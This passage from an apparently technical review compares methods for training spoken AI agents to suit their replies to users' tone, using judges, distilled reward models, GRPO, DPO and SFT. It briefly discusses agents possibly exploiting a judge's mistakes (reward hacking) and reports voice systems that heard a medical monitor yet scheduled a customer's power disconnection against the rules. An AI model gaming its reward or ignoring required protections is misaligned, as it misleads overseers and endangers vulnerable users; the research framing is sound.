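| Listening model that scores the audio directly | 0.618 |
| Separate parts, without PolyTone | 0.701 |
| Separate parts, with PolyTone | 0.723 |
| Separate parts, with the true labels for the user's voice | 0.776 |

Splitting the judge accounts for most of the improvement, and PolyTone adds only 0.022. Mistakes about the user's voice still cause a further loss of 0.053. A designer who makes synthetic prompts already knows their labels and can avoid this loss by giving the judge those labels.

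A free description of the tone worked better than an emotion label for the agent's own voice, probably because good replies seldom express a basic emotion. The benchmark's example replies sound supportive, apologetic, confident or professional, and a recogniser limited to emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger may have to label most of them neutral. A description can also distinguish a warm voice from a flat one. When four synthesisers spoke identical replies, AudioReasoner tended to describe two of the voices as calm, neutral or flat, and the experts also rated those two lowest.

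The judge ranked the same four synthesisers in the same order as the experts, but its average grades ranged only from 4.46 to 4.65, while the experts' ranged from 3.97 to 4.47. Differences in delivery therefore affected the judge's grades less than half as much as the experts'. This may be partly because the guideline allows a 4 for a reply whose words respond to sarcasm but whose tone is inappropriate. An agent trained on this score can gain more by improving its wording than by improving its voice.

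The judge also made large errors that nearly cancelled out. On emotion, it gave three end-to-end agents an average of 3.63, while the experts gave them 2.54. On gender, it gave them 2.95, while the experts gave them 3.57. The judge would seem nearly right from GPT-4o's overall scores alone, which were 3.08 from the judge and 2.91 from the experts. GRPO cancels an error that is the same for every reply to a prompt, but we can't tell from these figures whether the judge's errors were.

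The correlations have the same limitation. They mix different prompts and systems, including one that the team told to answer badly. The team also dropped any item on which all three experts disagreed, which makes the remaining grades easier to predict.

### From a slow judge to a fast reward

Scoring one answer takes several recognisers, calls to a text model, and a listening model that writes out its reasoning. That was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the team trained a single model to imitate the judge. The whole process had three steps.

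The team began with a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) warm-up of Kimi-Audio, an open parallel model. To create the demonstrations, a language model wrote a suitable reply and tone for each of 10,000 prompts, and a synthesiser spoke each reply ten times. Software removed versions with wrong words, and people chose from the rest. This produced about 100 hours of speech, and the team trained the model on all of it twice.

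**Distilling the judge.** The warmed-up agent answered up to 10,000 prompts 32 times each, with high randomness so that the answers would differ. The slow judge scored all of these answers, up to 320,000, and the team trained Qwen2.5-Omni to predict the scores from the two recordings. Listening models that score audio directly did worst in the comparison, but this one learned from hundreds of thousands of examples. With just 10 hours of labelled prompts, its scores reached a correlation of 0.7 with the slow judge's. Its agreement with people is probably lower, because it adds its own errors to those of the judge it imitates.

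The agent then trained with GRPO on 100,000 unlabelled synthetic prompts, generating eight answers to each. Every text and speech token in an answer received the same advantage.

The number of answers per prompt matters because, under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. Suppose the agent sympathises with the angry neighbour a quarter of the time, which the judge scores 5, and congratulates them the rest of the time, which it scores 1. Two answers would get the same score 62.5% of the time, but eight would all get the same score only 10% of the time. In the team's tests, performance fell noticeably with groups smaller than eight and didn't improve with larger ones.

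The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.2. Without it, the agent's score dropped significantly on VoiceBench, a test of general ability with spoken requests. The agent learned less about tone when the penalty was too strong.

### Did the agent improve?

The next table compares the benchmark judge's scores with ratings from ten people outside the project. They heard 30 prompts from each category, each with an agent's reply, and rated from 1 to 5 how naturally the two recordings fitted together.

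| Agent | Benchmark judge | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio before training | 2.350 | 2.699 |
| Chain that ignores the user's tone | 3.176 | 3.230 |
| GPT-4o voice mode | 3.403 | 3.564 |
| Kimi-Audio after SFT | 3.955 | 3.996 |
| Kimi-Audio after SFT and GRPO | 4.382 | 4.303 |
| Topline: chain given the true tone labels | 4.725 | 4.922 |

(These are the averages as printed. The judge's category scores for the GRPO agent actually average 4.347, and the listeners' scores for the topline average 4.869.)

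The human ratings deserve more weight than the benchmark score. The reward model learned from almost the same judge that runs the benchmark, with the same tone describer and scoring guideline, so the benchmark score will also rise if GRPO exploits that judge's mistakes. The ten listeners, who had never seen the guideline, rated the GRPO agent 0.31 points higher than the SFT agent. The judge's difference was 0.43 points, so the listeners heard most of the improvement it measured.

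The paper gives no margin of error for the ratings. If the average rating varies by about one point from prompt to prompt, a difference between two agents over 180 prompts has a standard error of about 0.1, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The listeners were more forgiving than the experts and often gave high marks when the tone was only slightly wrong.

In the human ratings, the gain was 0.57 points for gender, 0.29 each for emotion and sarcasm, and 0.12 for age. Some designers wouldn't want an agent to adapt to gender at all, since the benchmark calls for suggesting different gym clothes for a male and a female voice.

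GRPO on synthetic prompts alone did little for real speech, raising the judge's average score on the two real datasets only from 3.71 to 3.80. Adding recordings from those datasets to the GRPO prompts raised it to 4.17, close to the headline result for real speech. Training on IEMOCAP also raised the agent's score on MELD, so the gain wasn't specific to one dataset. Real prompts are fairly easy to collect at this stage because the distilled reward model doesn't need labels or model answers.

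The listeners gave each reply a single overall rating, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better wording from that of a better voice. The team also didn't train a second agent for comparison, with a reward that scored only the text.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards More Expressive Spoken LLMs*, repeated the comparison of SFT and GRPO in Chinese with another agent, Step-Audio-2-mini. They used a different reward, in which a text model scored the wording and a measure of emotion similarity scored the voice. Five people rated the replies from 0 to 5. GRPO raised the average from 3.90 to 4.32 for synthetic prompts and from 3.54 to 4.24 for recorded ones. Each method had only one training run, but the result suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on a particular judge or agent.

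Their paper also includes a good test of whether an agent uses the user's tone of voice. The team resynthesised 2,500 user requests without emotion, keeping the words and speaker the same. The GRPO agent's score for responding to the user's meaning fell from 77 to 37 when that meaning had depended largely on tone, and from 84 to 69 when the words made it clearer. The SFT agent's score fell by about as much in the tone-dependent cases, so both agents used tone and GRPO didn't increase reliance on it.

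### How many demonstrations reinforcement learning can replace

GRPO after a warm-up on 10 hours of demonstrations did about as well as SFT alone on 50 hours. With a 20-hour warm-up, it beat SFT on the full 100 hours. Needing fewer demonstrations is valuable because people had to choose each one by ear, though the comparison doesn't count the computation used to score 320,000 answers or run GRPO.

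The team also split 100 hours of labelled prompts between demonstrations and reward-model training. Results kept improving as more hours went to demonstrations, until the reward model had too little data to match the judge. A designer with little money for labelling should therefore spend most of it on demonstrations for the warm-up.

However, the agent needs enough demonstrations before GRPO can help. With only five hours of them, GRPO gave no improvement over SFT. The agent produced too few good answers for the reward model to learn what a good answer sounds like, so the reward was unreliable before GRPO began.

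Too much SFT caused a different problem. After more than ten passes through the demonstrations, the agent began giving short answers even when users asked for detail, because the demonstrations were short. A tone score might never show this, so the designer should also track answer length, which is easy to measure, from the start of SFT.

A model may be able to recognise a cue but seldom use it. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni answered 53% of questions about paralinguistic qualities correctly. But when safety required it to adjust its reply to a child's voice, as with a question about using a kitchen knife, it did so only 6% of the time. Across a wider set of such tests, it adjusted its reply 14.6% of the time, which rose to 29.0% when it was simply told to pay attention to the voice.

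*ParaBridge* tried to train the model to behave this way without the instruction. Good answers were too rare without the instruction, so GRPO trained on answers that the model gave with it. The GRPO model then scored only 15.7% without the instruction. *ParaBridge* instead has the model answer without the instruction and trains it to match the token probabilities it has with the instruction. This raised the score to 40.3% and required no reward model or written demonstrations. For an agent that can already recognise tone, this method may be a cheaper place to start than recording 10 hours of replies.

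### PALLM: rewarding the model for naming the emotion

*Aligning Paralinguistic Understanding and Generation in Speech LLMs via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to the problem of models relying on wording. The paper's model, Meta's PALLM, receives speech and writes text. It might congratulate a user who cheerfully says "I got 80% on my test" and comfort one who says it sadly.

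SFT taught the model to classify the user's tone as positive, neutral or negative, and to imitate replies that a text model had written from the transcript and the true tone label. GRPO then alternated between two tasks, with four answers per prompt:

- In the classification task, the model explains its reasoning and names the sentiment. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
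- In the reply task, the model reasons and then answers the user. A language model reads the transcript, the true emotion and the reply, and gives 1 if the reply suits the emotion and −1 if it doesn't.

The judge never has to identify the emotion from sound, so it avoids the fault that *ParaS2S* found in listening models. But every training prompt needs an emotion label. Kim and colleagues had about 19,600 labelled recordings, whereas the distilled reward in *ParaS2S* can score unlabelled speech.

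PALLM was tested on unseen recordings from Expresso and IEMOCAP, two of its training datasets, and on RAVDESS, which was kept out of training. RAVDESS is the hardest of the three to answer from the words alone, because its actors speak the same two neutral sentences in every emotion. GPT-4o received the true tone of each recording and judged whether PALLM's reply was appropriate.

| Model | Sentiment correct, Expresso | Reply appropriate, Expresso | Reply appropriate, IEMOCAP | Reply appropriate, RAVDESS |
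|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 39.9% | 67.4% | 61.4% | 39.7% |
| SFT on both tasks | 74% | 65% | 59% | 36% |
| SFT, then GRPO on replies | 74% | 73% | 70% | 44% |
| SFT, then GRPO on both tasks | 74% | 77% | 73% | 48% |

Adding the classification task improved the replies by three or four points on each dataset. Kim and colleagues conclude that it stops the model from using the words as a shortcut. The sentiment column suggests another explanation, at least for Expresso. GRPO left recognition at 74% while appropriate replies rose from 65% to 77%, so the model seems to have become better at using what it could already recognise. The classification reward checks only the final label, and a model could guess that label from the words and still describe the voice as "hesitant". Contrasting pairs like those in *ParaS2S* would test Kim and colleagues' claim more directly. The 48% on RAVDESS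 also leaves much room for improvement.

In a blind test on 100 Expresso recordings, people found 76% of PALLM's replies appropriate, compared with 62% after SFT alone and 68% for GPT-4o Audio. The improvement over SFT is probably real, but with so few recordings, the eight-point lead over GPT-4o Audio could easily be due to chance. These figures don't measure how replies sound, because PALLM doesn't speak.

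### Hearing the cue and acting on it

Newer systems can still recognise a cue and fail to act on it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems in September 2026 on 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes which action is right. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway and none applied the protective hold that the rules require.

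When the sound called for protection, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time, while they overreacted to only 12% of ordinary calls. For the four leading systems, Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would add just 0.04 to a score from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions would add 0.28. The systems did much better when their instructions stated what to do about the sound. Most of the recordings are synthetic and most were not checked by a person, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

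A correct emotion label is a weak reward target by itself, because an agent can recognise an emotion and still follow the speaker's words over their tone. The reward should also depend on what the agent does next, and the judge needs a written rule for assessing that. The training prompts should include quiet distress as well as panic. When the leading systems recognised acute alarm, they still followed the words 6% of the time, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion or resignation.

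## Whether to train the words, the voice or both

Yang and colleagues gave each spoken answer a single score and used it to train both the text and speech tokens. A designer can instead use the score to train only the text, and train the voice on example recordings. A designer can also score the wording and the voice separately and train each kind of token on its own score.

The choice depends largely on whether the judge can rank several deliveries as people would. If it can't, training the speech tokens on its scores mostly adds noise to the voice.

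### How well judges rank eight answers

Chen and colleagues tested this in *WavAlign* with two open agents, the interleaved model VITA-Audio and the parallel model Kimi-Audio. They gave each agent 40 prompts and sampled eight answers to nearly all of them. People rated the content from a transcript and the delivery from the audio, each from 1 to 5. Five listening models rated the same two qualities.

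The team measured within-prompt agreement by calculating the rank correlation between a judge's scores and people's scores for each prompt, then averaging across prompts. A value of 1 means the judge always puts the answers in the same order as people do, and 0 means its order is unrelated to theirs.

| Judge | VITA-Audio, content | VITA-Audio, delivery | Kimi-Audio, content | Kimi-Audio, delivery |
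|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Every judge ranked answers more accurately by content than by delivery. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a judge with a correlation of 0.50 picks the better of two answers about 67% of the time, and a judge with a correlation of 0.15 does so about 55% of the time.

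Correlations from eight answers are noisy, and an average over 40 prompts still has a standard error of about 0.06. The lowest delivery figures for VITA-Audio could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between content and delivery is too large to be explained by noise.

A judge can have a high correlation across all prompts and still rank responses to the same prompt poorly. GPT-4o-Audio had the second-highest overall correlation of the five judges on Kimi-Audio's delivery, 0.66, but the lowest within-prompt agreement.

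### What the agreement is worth in points

Suppose the designer samples eight answers and keeps the judge's favourite. If the judge's scores and people's ratings are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the expected improvement over a random answer is

$$\text{gain} = 1.42\,\rho\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's ratings for one prompt, and 1.42 is how many standard deviations the highest of eight normal draws lies above the mean, on average.

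For VITA-Audio, the average variance of people's ratings was 1.066 for content and 0.387 for delivery, so the standard deviations are about 1.03 and 0.62. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge,

$$\text{content: } 1.42 \times 0.499 \times 1.03 \approx 0.73, \qquad \text{delivery: } 1.42 \times 0.145 \times 0.62 \approx 0.13$$

Choosing answers by the judge's content score therefore gains almost three-quarters of a point of content, while choosing by its delivery score gains about an eighth of a point of delivery. The first gain is almost six times the second. A factor of 3.4 arises because the judge ranks delivery less accurately than content, and the remaining factor of 1.7 because the answers differ less in delivery than in content.

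| Agent and judge | Gain in content | Gain in delivery |
|---|---|---|
| VITA-Audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| VITA-Audio, Gemini 3 Flash | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| Kimi-Audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Kimi-Audio, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The calculation behind these figures treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one, assumes every prompt has the average spread, and does not account for ties between whole-number ratings. It also assumes a separate choice for each quality. Choosing by a single overall score would require compromises between qualities.

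Random disagreement among the human raters doesn't bias the estimated gain, because it lowers $\rho$ and raises $\sigma$ by amounts that cancel.

The same product $\rho\sigma$ determines how fast GRPO can improve an agent, even though GRPO doesn't simply keep the highest-scoring answer. Its advantages have a standard deviation of 1, so a small shift of probability towards high-scoring answers raises people's average rating in proportion to $\rho\sigma$. On these numbers, a content score would improve VITA-Audio's content nearly six times as fast as a delivery score would improve its delivery.

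The table also suggests that the case against training the voice may be temporary. With a better judge and an agent whose delivery varies more, delivery improves four times as much. Chen and colleagues themselves write that a better-calibrated audio judge might change their conclusions.

### What the gradients add

A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that an example makes to the agent's parameters. Chen and colleagues compared the gradient from the text tokens with the gradient from the speech tokens. In preference training, the text gradient was much larger. The cosine between the two gradients is 1 when they move the parameters in the same direction and −1 when they move them in opposite directions. It varied widely but averaged close to zero.

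The team concludes that better wording does not reliably improve the voice, and that weak, noisy updates from many speech tokens add up and disturb it. Arithmetic supports the second claim. If the score is unrelated to the voice, 450 speech tokens contribute 450 random updates with no average direction. Their sum is still about 21 times as large as a single update, because the sum of random updates grows with the square root of their number.

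The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated directions in a model with billions of parameters are almost always close to perpendicular. And if the text and speech gradients don't oppose each other, a designer could train both, each on its own score. Lin and colleagues found that the imbalance in size between the gradients also depends on whether text and speech tokens share a score. In their agent, the speech gradient averaged 0.69 times the size of the text gradient when all tokens shared a score, and 1.12 times when text and speech tokens had separate scores.

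### Preferences for the text, examples for the voice

The method in *WavAlign* combines GRPO and SFT in every update:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}$$

The SFT part trains text and speech tokens to imitate example answers, which keeps the voice close to good recordings. The GRPO part samples four new answers and has Gemini 2.5 Pro score their audio, but the scores train only the text tokens.

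A gate sets $\lambda$, the weight of the GRPO part, according to the scores $R$ of the four answers:

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = 0.8 \times \sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big) \times \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{4}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The middle factor is small unless at least one answer is acceptable (scores 3 or more). The last factor is small unless the scores differ, and it reaches 1 when half the answers score 5 and half score 1. The factor of 0.8 leaves SFT at least a fifth of the weight.

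The four replies to the angry neighbour scored 5, 4, 4 and 1. Their variance is 2.25, so the last factor is 0.56. The best score is 5, so the middle factor is 0.88 if the slope $k$ is 1 (the paper doesn't give its value). Multiplying the three factors gives a raw weight of 0.40. The method then smooths the weight by adding a tenth of the raw weight to nine-tenths of the previous weight. If the previous weight was 0.15, the new weight is 0.17, and SFT gets the other 0.83. A group that scored 2, 2, 1 and 1 would give a raw weight of only 0.01.

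The gate is sensible, but a judge that scored the answers at random could open it as wide as one that ranked them correctly. In the reported training, the weight settled between 0.35 and 0.55, which requires an average variance of at least 1.75. People's content ratings for VITA-Audio had a variance of 1.07, so Gemini's scores probably varied more than people's would have.

Another problem is that if a well-worded answer happens to come out in a dull voice, the judge's lower score counts against the words. A judge that reads only the transcript would avoid this, but it wouldn't detect when the agent said something different from what it wrote.

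### What happened to VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of training VITA-Audio on the same mixture of 13,510 prompts. VStyle, their benchmark for expressive speech, tests how well the agent controls the acoustic qualities of its voice, follows style instructions, plays roles and shows empathy. OpenAudioBench tests knowledge and reasoning from the agent's text.

| Version of VITA-Audio | VStyle, style instructions | VStyle, empathy | VStyle, average | OpenAudioBench |
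|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.76 | 4.01 | 2.55 | 55.0 |
| SFT | 2.29 | 3.42 | 2.59 | 50.7 |
| DPO on all tokens | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 35.1 |
| DPO on text only | 1.64 | 4.38 | 2.56 | 54.4 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 1.64 | 3.95 | 2.43 | 55.4 |
| GRPO on text only | 1.93 | 4.02 | 2.56 | 56.2 |
| Hybrid of SFT and text-only GRPO | 2.25 | 4.44 | 2.91 | 57.6 |

Restricting GRPO to the text avoided the small loss in expressiveness but didn't improve on the original agent. The agent improved only when the team added SFT. This hybrid followed style instructions about as well as the SFT version and scored higher on empathy than any other version. DPO on the text alone also raised the empathy score, so that part of VStyle seems to depend heavily on the words.

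The most direct test of which tokens to train keeps the hybrid and its gate but lets GRPO train all tokens. Compared with the text-only version in the same set of tests, the VStyle average fell from 2.92 to 2.50 and a reasoning score fell from 55.2 to 48.8. However, removing only the smoothing of $\lambda$ lowered the VStyle average almost as much, to 2.53. Each setting has only one score, so it is hard to know how much of either difference would remain if the training were repeated.

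Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the reward and the VStyle scores, so the hybrid may partly have learned that model's preferences. People also preferred the hybrid to the original agent, but they didn't compare it with the other versions. If GRPO on all tokens had taught the agent to exploit Gemini's mistakes about delivery, its VStyle score should have risen, because Gemini was the judge there too. The score fell, which looks more like noise than reward hacking.

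The collapse under DPO is weaker evidence about the voice than it seems, because the agent's text got much worse too. The choice of preference pairs may have caused this. The team paired the best and worst of eight answers, ranked by an equal mix of content and delivery scores. Content scores varied more, so they probably determined most pairs, but DPO also used those pairs to train hundreds of speech tokens.

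DPO can work well when the replies in each pair differ only in voice. Lin and colleagues paired two versions of the same reply, spoken at different emotional intensities. On recorded prompts, DPO raised listeners' ratings from 3.54 to 4.05 out of 5. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025), which describes an earlier agent from StepFun, reports a problem more like the one in *WavAlign*. After DPO on all tokens, the agent's text and speech no longer matched properly, so its developers excluded the speech tokens from the loss.

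Kimi-Audio is an exception to the pattern in *WavAlign*. GRPO on all its tokens raised the VStyle average slightly, from 2.56 to 2.65, and the hybrid reached 2.90. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with people about delivery was also twice as high for Kimi-Audio as for VITA-Audio.

### Why ParaS2S got a better result

Yang and colleagues also trained Kimi-Audio with GRPO on all tokens, and listeners rated the result 0.31 points higher than the SFT version. At each step, Kimi-Audio produces a text token and a speech token, and the GRPO objective multiplies their probabilities, so training can't reward one token without the other.

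| | *WavAlign*, GRPO on all tokens | *ParaS2S* |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | General listening model | Model trained on scored answers from the same agent |
| Preparation | None | SFT on expressive replies |
| Answers per prompt | 4 | 8 |
| Prompts per update | 1 | 32 |
| KL coefficient | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Main test | VStyle | Replies suited to the user's voice |

The judge is a plausible explanation, because the reward model in *ParaS2S* was trained on many answers to each prompt from the agent it would later score. But nobody has published how well it agrees with people when comparing answers to the same prompt, so we don't know whether it ranks deliveries better than Gemini does.

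The warm-up may also matter, because GRPO needs some good deliveries to reinforce. Chen and colleagues tried SFT followed by reinforcement learning on VITA-Audio, and its OpenAudioBench score fell to 47.4. But this is a poor test of a warm-up on expressive speech, because their SFT data ranged from mathematics to poetry and they report no VStyle score for this version.

The benchmark could also make the results look more opposed than they are. *ParaS2S* measures whether a reply suits the user's voice, but its listeners give a single rating that covers both wording and delivery. GRPO may have improved Kimi-Audio's wording while the strong KL penalty protected its voice.

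The number of scored answers in each update deserves as much attention as these three explanations. Yang and colleagues used 256, while the settings in *WavAlign* imply four, or 16 if the batch size applies to each of its four processors. Averaging over 256 answers makes random noise eight times smaller than with four answers, or four times smaller than with 16, which could make a weak signal about delivery usable. The *ParaS2S* score kept rising as the team put more prompts in each update, though with diminishing returns.

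### A test with the same agent and data

Lin and colleagues came close to answering this question by training the same agent, Step-Audio-2-mini, in all three ways. Their GRPO version applied a combined score to every token, as in *ParaS2S*. Their hybrid followed *WavAlign*. Their own method, ALPO, scored wording and voice separately and applied each score only to the corresponding tokens.

To see what separate scores can add, suppose the agent gives the angry neighbour four replies. The judge gives each reply one score for its words and one for its voice, with 1 for good and 0 for bad.

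| Reply | Combined score | Shared advantage | Advantage for the words | Advantage for the voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good words, good voice | 2 | +1.41 | +1 | +1 |
| Good words, bad voice | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Bad words, good voice | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Bad words, bad voice | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |

When each of two replies has either good words or a good voice, but not both, the agent learns nothing from them if words and voice share one advantage. Separate advantages let it learn from the good part of each reply and unlearn the bad part.

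These are the results on recorded human prompts. A text model scored response quality, software measured the emotion, and five people rated replies to 50 of the prompts on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Version | Response quality | Correct emotion | Emotion similarity | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.8 | 66.2 | 42.4 | 3.54 |
| GRPO, combined score on all tokens | 74.4 | 69.3 | 48.7 | 4.24 |
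| Hybrid, GRPO on text only | 72.9 | 62.9 | 44.3 | not rated |
| ALPO, separate scores | 77.8 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 4.72 |

So training the speech tokens improved this agent, and separate scores improved it further. The reward for the voice compared the reply's emotion with a reference recording and with typical examples of the target emotion. "Emotion similarity" in the table is the same measure, so the listeners' ratings are better evidence. Listeners also rated ALPO well above GRPO on synthetic prompts, at 4.78 and 4.32. The difference was much smaller in Gemini 3.1 Pro's pairwise comparisons on the synthetic test, where ALPO won 63.0% overall and GRPO 61.5%.

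The team also tried scaling the two scores separately but applying both to all tokens. This version did about as well as ordinary GRPO, which suggests that applying each score only to its own tokens caused most of the gain. But ALPO also averages its loss separately over text and speech tokens, which changes how much each kind counts.

The hybrid's result is less convincing. It scored below SFT on response quality and correct emotion, which is odd because it includes SFT, and the team may not have tuned it as well as the original. They trained each version only once.

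### When a score concerns both kinds of token

Some qualities depend on both the words and the voice. In *DuraS2ST*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a speech translator whose output has to last as long as the original, as film dubbing requires. The translator writes a plan before it speaks. A score for translation quality trains both the plan and the spoken translation, while a score for duration trains only the spoken part. This is meant to avoid penalising a good plan because the speech came out too long.

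But the plan often determines the length. In the paper's example, a Chinese phrase can become either "You're right" or "I think you are absolutely right about that". If the plan contains the long version, the only way to fit the available time is to speak faster. GRPO reduced the relative error in duration from 7.9% to 6.8% for Chinese to English and hardly changed it for English to Chinese. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the duration score from the plan.

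A similar problem could arise with an apology. If the agent writes "Oh no, that's awful!", a calm voice will sound wrong however well the speech tokens produce it. The designer should let a score train every token that can fix the fault, including the text tokens, even if the fault is heard in the audio.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) takes a more flexible approach with text models, assigning each score to individual tokens instead of dividing the answer into fixed parts. In tests with database queries, this method improved average accuracy by 1.3 and 1.6 points over spreading the same advantages evenly. It also sped up learning when only a few tokens determined a score. After ten steps of training to use software tools, the model produced the required format 97% of the time, compared with 2% and 4% for two methods that spread the scores evenly.

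### An experiment that would decide

The easiest next step, which needs no training, is to sample eight answers per prompt from the warmed-up agent in *ParaS2S* and have people rate the delivery. A team could then measure how well the *ParaS2S* reward model and a general listening model each agree with those ratings among answers to the same prompt.

A full experiment would train Kimi-Audio in eight ways, covering every combination of these choices:

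- a general listening model or the trained reward model as the judge
- the original agent or one warmed up on expressive replies
- GRPO on the text tokens or on all tokens

The KL penalty, the prompts and the number of answers per update should be the same in every run, and each run needs at least three repeats. To test the voice alone, the team could fix the text of each reply, have every trained agent generate only the speech tokens, and ask listeners to compare the recordings. The team would also want listeners to rate ordinary replies, since a test with fixed text can't show whether an agent's words and voice suit each other.

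If training all tokens improved the voice only with the trained reward model, the disagreement would be due to the choice of judge. If it improved the voice only after the warm-up, the disagreement would be due to a lack of good examples to reinforce without the warm-up. If the score on the *ParaS2S* benchmark rose but listeners heard no difference in the fixed-text recordings, most of the gain would have come from the wording.

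Until someone runs this, the evidence favours measuring a judge's within-prompt agreement on delivery before deciding what to train. If it is close to zero, the designer should train only the text and use SFT for the voice. If it is clearly positive, as it was for Gemini 3 Flash with Kimi-Audio, a separate score for the speech tokens is worth trying, with large updates and a KL penalty.

### Scores for parts of an answer

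Even a separate score for the voice applies to hundreds of speech tokens at once, so several teams have tried to identify which part of a recording caused a low score.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *M5-TTS*, do this for pronunciation errors in a small speech synthesiser. They transcribe several readings of the same text and count the errors at each character. The local advantage of reading $i$ at character $j$ is

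$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\mu_j - e_{i,j}}{\sigma_j}$$

where $e_{i,j}$ is the number of errors there, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the readings. If one reading in four gets a character wrong, its advantage at that character is −1.73, and the other three readings get +0.58. Characters that every reading gets right have an advantage of zero.

An error may begin before it becomes audible, so the method passes part of any penalty back to earlier characters in the same clause. The character just before the error gets −0.64 and the one before that −0.23. Software then finds when the synthesiser spoke each character in the recording. The method halves the local advantages and adds them to an overall advantage for speaker similarity and pauses.

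With this training, the synthesiser's character error rate in Chinese fell from 1.70% to 1.37%, and its word error rate in English from 3.60% to 2.91%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the local scores from that of the overall ones. Transcripts can be used to locate word errors, but not a loss of warmth in the voice.

Other methods could in principle locate faults in style:

- *TAPD* (2026) uses a speech synthesiser as a teacher. The teacher evaluates longer and longer openings of the agent's own recording, and the method credits each new chunk of audio with the likelihood it adds. The two models don't need to share a token system, because the teacher works from the sound.
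- *HPRO* combines emotion rewards for whole sentences with feedback on words and on individual frames of audio.
- *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) trains two contrasting models from unpaired examples of good and bad speech. The tokens to which the models give very different probabilities get the most weight in training.

A teacher can also give detailed feedback on the text alone. An agent may answer better when it only writes than when it also speaks, so *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the agent's writing mode to supervise each text token of its spoken answers. A penalty keeps the agent's speech predictions close to those of the original model. *WavAlign* treats text and speech separately in the same way, but uses a judge.

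A designer with a good synthesiser can avoid training speech tokens. *Beyond Speech Captions* (2026) trains a model to write a style instruction for each reply, which a frozen synthesiser then follows. The reward is higher when the instruction makes the speech tokens of a real recording of that reply more probable, and there are penalties for instructions that are too short, generic or repetitive. Training therefore only has to improve a line or two of text. Like any reward based on a single recording, this one may give a lower score to an equally good alternative.

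Detailed feedback doesn't always justify the extra computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested rewards for individual reasoning steps in a small text model. One method judged each step by generating several continuations from it, which took up 91% of all the tokens generated. It beat ordinary GRPO when both had the same number of updates, but finished 14.3 percentage points behind when both had the same number of tokens. Aligning a transcript with a recording takes much less computation because it needs no extra answers. A method that runs a large teacher or judge on every chunk of speech may still need a lot, so the designer should compare it with ordinary GRPO given the same computing time.

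## Combining scores for content, sound and emotion

Even when words and voice are scored separately, the voice scores can conflict. Clear pronunciation, clean sound and fitting emotion all depend on the same speech tokens, so a change that improves one can harm another.

Arora and colleagues studied this competition by training one agent on four kinds of preference, first separately and then together. The agent takes turns with the user. It transcribes what the user said, writes a reply and then speaks it. (The team also trained a full-duplex agent.)

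### Four sets of preference pairs

The conversations came from Switchboard, about 300 hours of recorded telephone calls in English. At each turn the agent wrote ten candidate replies and spoke each one several times. Automatic scorers then chose 165,700 pairs for DPO.

| Set | Pairs | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 51,100 | Text that scores above 6 out of 10 and repeats itself little | Text that scores below 5 or repeats itself a lot |
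| Sound quality | 32,000 | Highest UTMOS score | Lowest UTMOS score |
| Intelligibility | 61,000 | Lowest word error rate, and no more than 25% | Word error rate at least 5 points higher |
| Emotion | 21,600 | Closest to the human's reply, according to emotion2vec | Furthest from it, by a margin of at least 2% |

The content scores came from a large text model, Qwen2.5-72B, which judged whether a reply was coherent, relevant and grounded in the conversation.

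In the three voice sets, both replies in a pair have the same text. Without this rule, a lively "Congratulations!" might beat a flat "I see", and DPO would make the word "congratulations" more likely along with the lively voice. The agent writes before it speaks, so the log-probability of a reply splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(\text{text}, \text{speech}) = \log \pi(\text{text}) + \log \pi(\text{speech} \mid \text{text})$$

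When two replies have the same text, the text part cancels out of the DPO loss, so training affects only the speech. For the content pairs, the team trained only the text part. They also tried training the speech on content preferences, but training the text part alone gave the strongest and most stable results.

Keeping the text the same makes it fair to compare two recordings, but it doesn't ensure that either has the right emotion. The human in the reference recording usually says something different from the agent. In one conversation, the human answers "Oh, my gosh! So, who?" while the trained agent says it's glad the user is doing well. Surprise suits the human's answer but could sound odd in the agent's reply.

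### One score at a time, then all together

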